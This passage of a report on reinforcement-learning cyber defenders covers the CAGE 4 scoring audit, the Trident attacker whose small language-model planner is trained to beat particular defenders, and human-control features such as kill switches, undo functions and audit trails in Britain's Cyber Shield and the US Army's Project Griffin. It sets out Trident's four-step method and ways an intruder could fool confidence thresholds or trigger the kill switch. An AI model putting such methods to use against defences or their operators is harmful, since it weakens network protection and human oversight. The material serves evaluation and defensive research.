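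The score also includes a penalty that the challenge's reward tables do not list. The team loses one point each time it orders a machine restored to a clean state, which stands for the machine's downtime. KEEP orders about 77 restorations per episode, and the penalty makes up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert orders 37. On the same episodes the two defenders are 50.89 points apart, and the difference in their restoration penalties accounts for 40.3 of those points, so most of the gap does not measure how well each one keeps intruders out. The penalty does reflect unnecessary restorations, though, because only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations hit a compromised machine, and it wipes about 42 clean ones in an average episode.

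Scores also depend on when a defender sends its orders. A restoration takes five steps, and the simulator ignores any order sent to an agent that is still busy. It reports no error, but it still deducts a point if the ignored order was a restoration. Both reference defenders check whether an agent is busy before they send an order. When the auditors switched this check off, KEEP lost another 99.58 points per episode and H-MARL Expert another 145.98. H-MARL Expert's loss more than doubled even though its agents carried out exactly the same actions as before and events on the network were the same.

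A released defender is also only one of the defenders its training method can produce. The auditors repaired some faults in KEEP's training program and trained KEEP from scratch three times with different random seeds, which gave scores of −189.97, −218.71 and −316.72. The auditors then read five published tables that compare defenders or attackers on CAGE 4. None gives all four facts needed to compare two scores: which trained agent produced each score, how the researchers sampled the episodes, what they counted, and which attacker the defender faced. One table compares a team of seven agents with teams of five.

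### Attackers built to do more damage

The standard attacker in CAGE 4 picks its targets at random and spends much of its time exploring. The auditors specified a harsher attacker by hand rather than training one. It has the same actions but takes full control of machines sooner and spends more of its time doing damage from them. Against it, KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843, so both losses grew about sixfold.

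A test with a wider variety of scripted attackers is not necessarily harder. The auditors also ran KEEP against eight scripted attackers from the Trident framework, and seven of them did less damage than the standard attacker. A defender can score well on average against many attackers because most of them are weak.

Trident's main purpose is to train attackers against a particular defender. Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT*, built it in four parts:

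1. A program and a language model condense the logs of earlier attacks into a short summary.
2. A second language model, the planner, reads the summary and writes a strategy for a whole episode. It has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.
3. A third model turns the strategy into code, which runs in the simulator against a working defender.
4. The planner receives a reward for each stage of the intrusion that succeeded and a penalty for failed or invalid actions, and training adjusts it towards the strategies that earned most.

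The researchers trained only the planner, with a separate one for each defender. Training requires a working copy of the defender but no access to its internals. The hardware was modest, with two graphics processors for training and a third to run the other models. The table gives each defender's average score against the standard attacker and against the Trident attacker trained against it.

| CAGE 4 defender | Standard attacker | Trident attacker | Increase in loss |
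|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained from its public code | −202 | −2,084 | 930% |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −850 | 541% |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −2,242 | 138% |
| Five agents that each learn separately | −171 | −1,717 | 903% |

Masukawa and colleagues report that the defenders' performance fell by 628%, the average of the last column. The fall can exceed 100% because the scores start below zero and can drop much further. The percentage is the extra loss divided by the original loss, so a fall of 100% means that the loss has doubled, and a fall of 628% means that it is about 7.3 times as large.

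Measuring the increase in loss as a percentage favours defenders that were poor to begin with. Against Trident, the second version of H-MARL lost 1,301 more points and H-MARL Expert lost 717 more, yet the second version looks four times as robust in percentage terms because its original loss was seven times as large. The four defenders' combined loss rose by 376%. Even KEEP's −2,084 is far better than the −6,593 of a team that does nothing, although a stronger attacker would probably lower that figure too.

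Training the planner mattered. The same model untrained raised the defenders' losses by 183% on average, and the larger GPT-4o, an older model from OpenAI, raised them by 49%. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4o because the researchers had refined their prompts on the smaller model. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning raised losses by 36%, and one of the defenders did better against it than against the standard script.

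The two studies together suggest that an attacker can do part of the damage without learning. H-MARL Expert averaged −883 against the auditors' hand-specified attacker over six sets of random draws, slightly worse than the −850 it scored against Trident. Trident hurt KEEP about twice as much as the hand-specified attacker did, though the two teams tested different trained copies of KEEP. The auditors' attacker is not independent of Trident, because they wrote it in the format that Trident's planner uses for its strategies. Still, a developer could run a similar test before training an attacker.

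Masukawa and colleagues repeated the experiment in CyberWheel, a second simulator, where a good defender's score is positive. Their attacker, which uses a language-model planner, cut the score from 4,575 to 36, a fall of 99%. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did slightly better, cutting it to −66. The language-model planner is therefore not always the strongest test, and developers looking for a defender's weaknesses should try several kinds of attacker.

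### Whether retraining restores performance

The obvious fix is to train the defender against the attacker that beat it. Masukawa and colleagues did not retrain any defender, so their results cannot show whether this works. Potteiger and colleagues found that in CAGE 2, retraining KEEP against their learned attackers recovered most of the performance it had lost.

The result in CAGE 4 was much weaker. The auditors continued KEEP's training against their hand-specified attacker in three separate runs, which gained 25, 72 and 109 points per episode, or 2% to 10% of the loss that attacker causes. Against a milder version of the same attacker, one run gained 70 points and the other two ended 52 and 124 points below where they had started. Those declines held when the auditors scored the two runs again with new random draws.

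Several things could explain the difference. KEEP's training program discards four fifths of the episodes it generates, and the auditors kept its default learning rates, so better training might achieve more. A better defence against this attacker is certainly possible, since a simple rule that can see which machines are compromised scores about −275 against it. But a real defender sees only alerts, and it is unclear how much of that gap training could close.

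Like Potteiger and colleagues, the auditors did not train a new attacker against the repaired defender. Retraining can restore performance against a known attacker, but not reliably, and these studies do not show how long the repair would last against an attacker that also adapts.

### Moving a defender to another network

A defender trained in a simulator is useful only if what it learned still works elsewhere. The smallest change is a different network in the same simulator. CAGE 4 varies the number of machines in every episode, with 3 to 10 user machines and 1 to 6 servers in each subnet. KEEP represents the network as a graph so that it can handle unfamiliar layouts, but its released training program uses a single layout. When the auditors compared this with training on a fresh layout each time, the single layout scored higher at all four earlier checkpoints but finished 70 points behind.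 They used only one random seed, so the evidence is weak, but a developer who stopped that comparison early would have picked the wrong method. Performance can drop sharply on a changed network, as Cardiff's policy did when Hammar and colleagues shuffled the CAGE 2 network.

The rules also change between simulators. Every action in CAGE 2 finishes in one step, but some actions in CAGE 4 take several. A defender trained only in CAGE 2 would not have learned to wait for a busy agent. In the experiment with the busy check, this one mismatch lowered KEEP's score by about 100 points per episode, twice the gap between the two reference defenders. A real network differs from any simulator in many more ways.

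Trident worked in both CAGE 4 and CyberWheel, but Masukawa and colleagues trained new planners for each and had to adapt the prompts, log parsers and rewards by hand. This shows that the training method carries over between environments, but not whether a trained attacker or defender would.

An emulated network is closer to reality than a simulated one because it runs real operating systems and commands on virtual machines. Hammar and Stadler's intrusion-prevention policies kept working when the researchers moved them from a simulator to an emulated network of 31 components. However, the researchers had built the simulator from measurements of that same network, so the result is weaker evidence that policies would transfer to a network nobody has measured. Jaromír Janisch and colleagues reported in 2023 that an attacker trained in a simulator could run on an emulated network through a shared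 interface.

*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* explains that almost all the evidence on trained defenders comes from simulators and small emulated testbeds, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a production network. An organisation could run a trained defender on its network without letting it act, compare its proposed actions with what the staff did, and learn how often it would have wiped a clean machine. The trial would not show how an intruder reacts to the defender, because the intruder would never see it act.

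### What organisations use today

The auditors know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. Automated response is common, though. Many organisations use playbooks, which are fixed rules that people write in advance. When a known signature appears, the software isolates or reinstalls the machine without anyone's approval. A playbook is a commitment like the ones studied earlier, and an attacker who knows the rule can avoid the signature or trigger it on purpose. Its owner can also read it, which matters a lot to the people who answer for its mistakes.

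In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), the centre's Dave Chismon argues that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, because defensive success is hard to measure and a mistake damages a live system. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. Martin reports that Chismon also said a shutdown caused by a botched defence would look to some board members much like one caused by an attacker, except that they would have an employee to shout at.

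The argument has a gap, because playbooks already act without a person weighing each case. Chismon's own framework for judging automation helps explain why organisations tolerate them. It rates an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop affects one person, and staff can reverse it in minutes, whereas blocking the gateway affects every customer. A playbook is also completely predictable, unlike a trained neural network, even when both take the same action.

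Operators need a defender to be predictable, but the mixed strategies in the earlier sections work by keeping the attacker from guessing the defender's next move. An operator can meet both needs by knowing the probabilities without knowing each draw in advance. In the two-server example, the owner can approve a rule that watches the first server five eighths of the time, and the software can record each draw for later inspection. This is much harder with a neural network, because its probabilities change with every observation and nobody can write its behaviour down as a short rule.

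Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British pilot in which departments used frontier models to look for weaknesses in the government's public code. Filtering out low-confidence findings kept the human reviewers' work manageable, but the remaining findings still had to go through the ordinary process for repairing software. A second phase will add more departments and closed-source systems.

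According to Information Security Buzz, joint guidance from the NCSC and its counterparts in the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warns that agents connected to tools, memory and outside data give attackers more points to attack, and that organisations may grant an agent more privileges than it needs.

### Britain's Cyber Shield

The NCSC is developing a much more ambitious system, Cyber Shield, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It first mentioned the system in April 2026, and Muncaster (2026) reported further details in July in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. Attacking and defending agents would work together across government and critical industries. The attacking agents would look for weaknesses, and the defending agents would repair them and contain intrusions, within limits set by system owners, government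 bodies or regulators. The NCSC plans to start with partners in government and critical sectors, then move to commercial systems.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* reports that Peter Haigh, the agency's deputy chief technology officer, said the system would need agents reliable and explainable enough to make significant changes in real time. The agents would also need to cooperate securely across organisations while each organisation keeps control of its own agents, share what they learn about threats, and support national measures such as blocking known malicious domains.

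Two months later, Chismon described making safe changes in real time as an unsolved problem. He said the NCSC would soon publish a research agenda to help solve it. CPO Magazine expects the first agents to focus on finding weaknesses and threats, with automatic containment a much longer-term goal.

Critics in the industry doubt that organisations can use a system like Cyber Shield at the promised speed. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio pointed to old equipment, slow patching and the cost for public bodies. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked who would act on everything a national scanner found. Michael Jepson, who leads penetration testing at CybaVerse, argued that organisations are mostly breached through weak passwords, poor use of multi-factor authentication and bad configuration, not the sophisticated attacks that Cyber Shield is meant to stop. These objections concern the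 conditions for a useful system more than the agents themselves, since even an agent that restores a server in a second helps little if the intruder still has the administrator's password.

A shared national system would also face the frozen defender problem on a larger scale. If many organisations ran the same policy, an attacker could study it at the weakest of them and use the results against all of them. Sharing lessons between agents would speed up the response to a new attack but also spread false lessons, the danger Kott and colleagues saw in a captured agent. The published list of functions includes securing cooperation between agents, but not how they would resist an attacker who learns from them.

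### Project Griffin and human control

The US Army is closer to buying defensive agents. In the spring of 2026 it invited 14 companies to a wargame in which an enemy launched thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. The exercise produced a list of about 20 possible projects, and the Army chose three to begin with, according to Breaking Defense (2026). One would deploy deception agents. Another, Project Griffin, would use AI agents to analyse data from the Army's network sensors and act on the threats they find.

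The request that the Army published in August set out how people should control these agents. DefenseScoop and SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026) list the main requirements:

- Administrators can set, adjust and audit confidence thresholds, which determine how strong a response the agents may take.
- A master kill switch stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels of response within seconds.
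- An undo function reverses commands that the agents have triggered.
- The system keeps an automatic audit trail.
- The agents assume that an attacker may already be inside the network, and they distinguish real threats from false alarms.

The agents' actions range from temporary firewall blocks to patching software. The Army also wants to limit the cost of running the language models and worries about the agents' security. An official said that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would make matters worse (Harper, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*). By late October the Army had chosen Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology to support the project (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*).

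Like the belief thresholds that Hammar and Stadler derived, the confidence thresholds require stronger evidence for more disruptive responses. They protect the network only if the confidence figure is right. In the earlier sensor example, three alerts in a row raised the belief in an intrusion to 84%, but the correct figure was 7.5% if the attacker had been baiting the sensor with harmless traffic. If an administrator had set the threshold for wiping a machine at 80%, the agent would have been authorised to wipe it when an intrusion was unlikely, and an audit trail would show that the agent had followed its instructions.

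The kill switch and the undo function make up for each other's weaknesses. Even if the switch works within seconds, software can place a firewall block long before a person presses it, so the switch mainly stops actions still waiting to run. The undo function can then remove the block, but it cannot recover evidence that a restoration wiped from a machine's memory, or orders that customers placed elsewhere in the meantime. An intruder could also turn the defence off by triggering the switch or by setting off enough false alarms to frighten the staff into using it.

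Army leaders say that people remain responsible. In August Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, told reporters, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk", according to DefenseScoop. Two months later his command's AI task force had mapped out an entire cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts, according to Mitchell (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army is also considering a "risk continuum", which would vary human involvement with the situation and might allow agents more autonomy in wartime.

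The CAGE 4 audit included an initial test of how much a supervisor adds to a trained defender. The auditors wrote a scripted supervisor that sees which machines are compromised and orders the defender's agents to restore them, with a minimum gap between orders to the same agent. Even with perfect knowledge of which machines were compromised, the supervisor added only about 12 points to KEEP's score and 3 to H-MARL Expert's against the standard attacker. It added far more against the hand-specified attacker, provided that its orders reached agents that were free to act.

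| Supervised defender | Score without supervision | Orders carried out if sent at once | Points gained | Orders carried out if sent only to idle agents | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −1,116 | 60.5% | 452 | 99.0% | 625 |
| H-MARL Expert | −843 | 35.8% | 99 | 98.9% | 415 |

When the supervisor sent its orders immediately, the simulator dropped nearly two thirds of those meant for H-MARL Expert's agents because the agents were busy. The auditors first concluded from these results that H-MARL Expert was harder to direct than KEEP, but most of the difference disappeared once the supervisor waited for idle agents. The supervisor was a script with perfect knowledge, so the figures don't measure how quickly or how well a person would judge. They do show that an operator's order can fail without the operator knowing. The simulator's log records only the actions that agents carried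 out, so a dropped order appears there as an agent doing nothing. Project Griffin's audit trail would need to record what people ordered as well as what the agents did.
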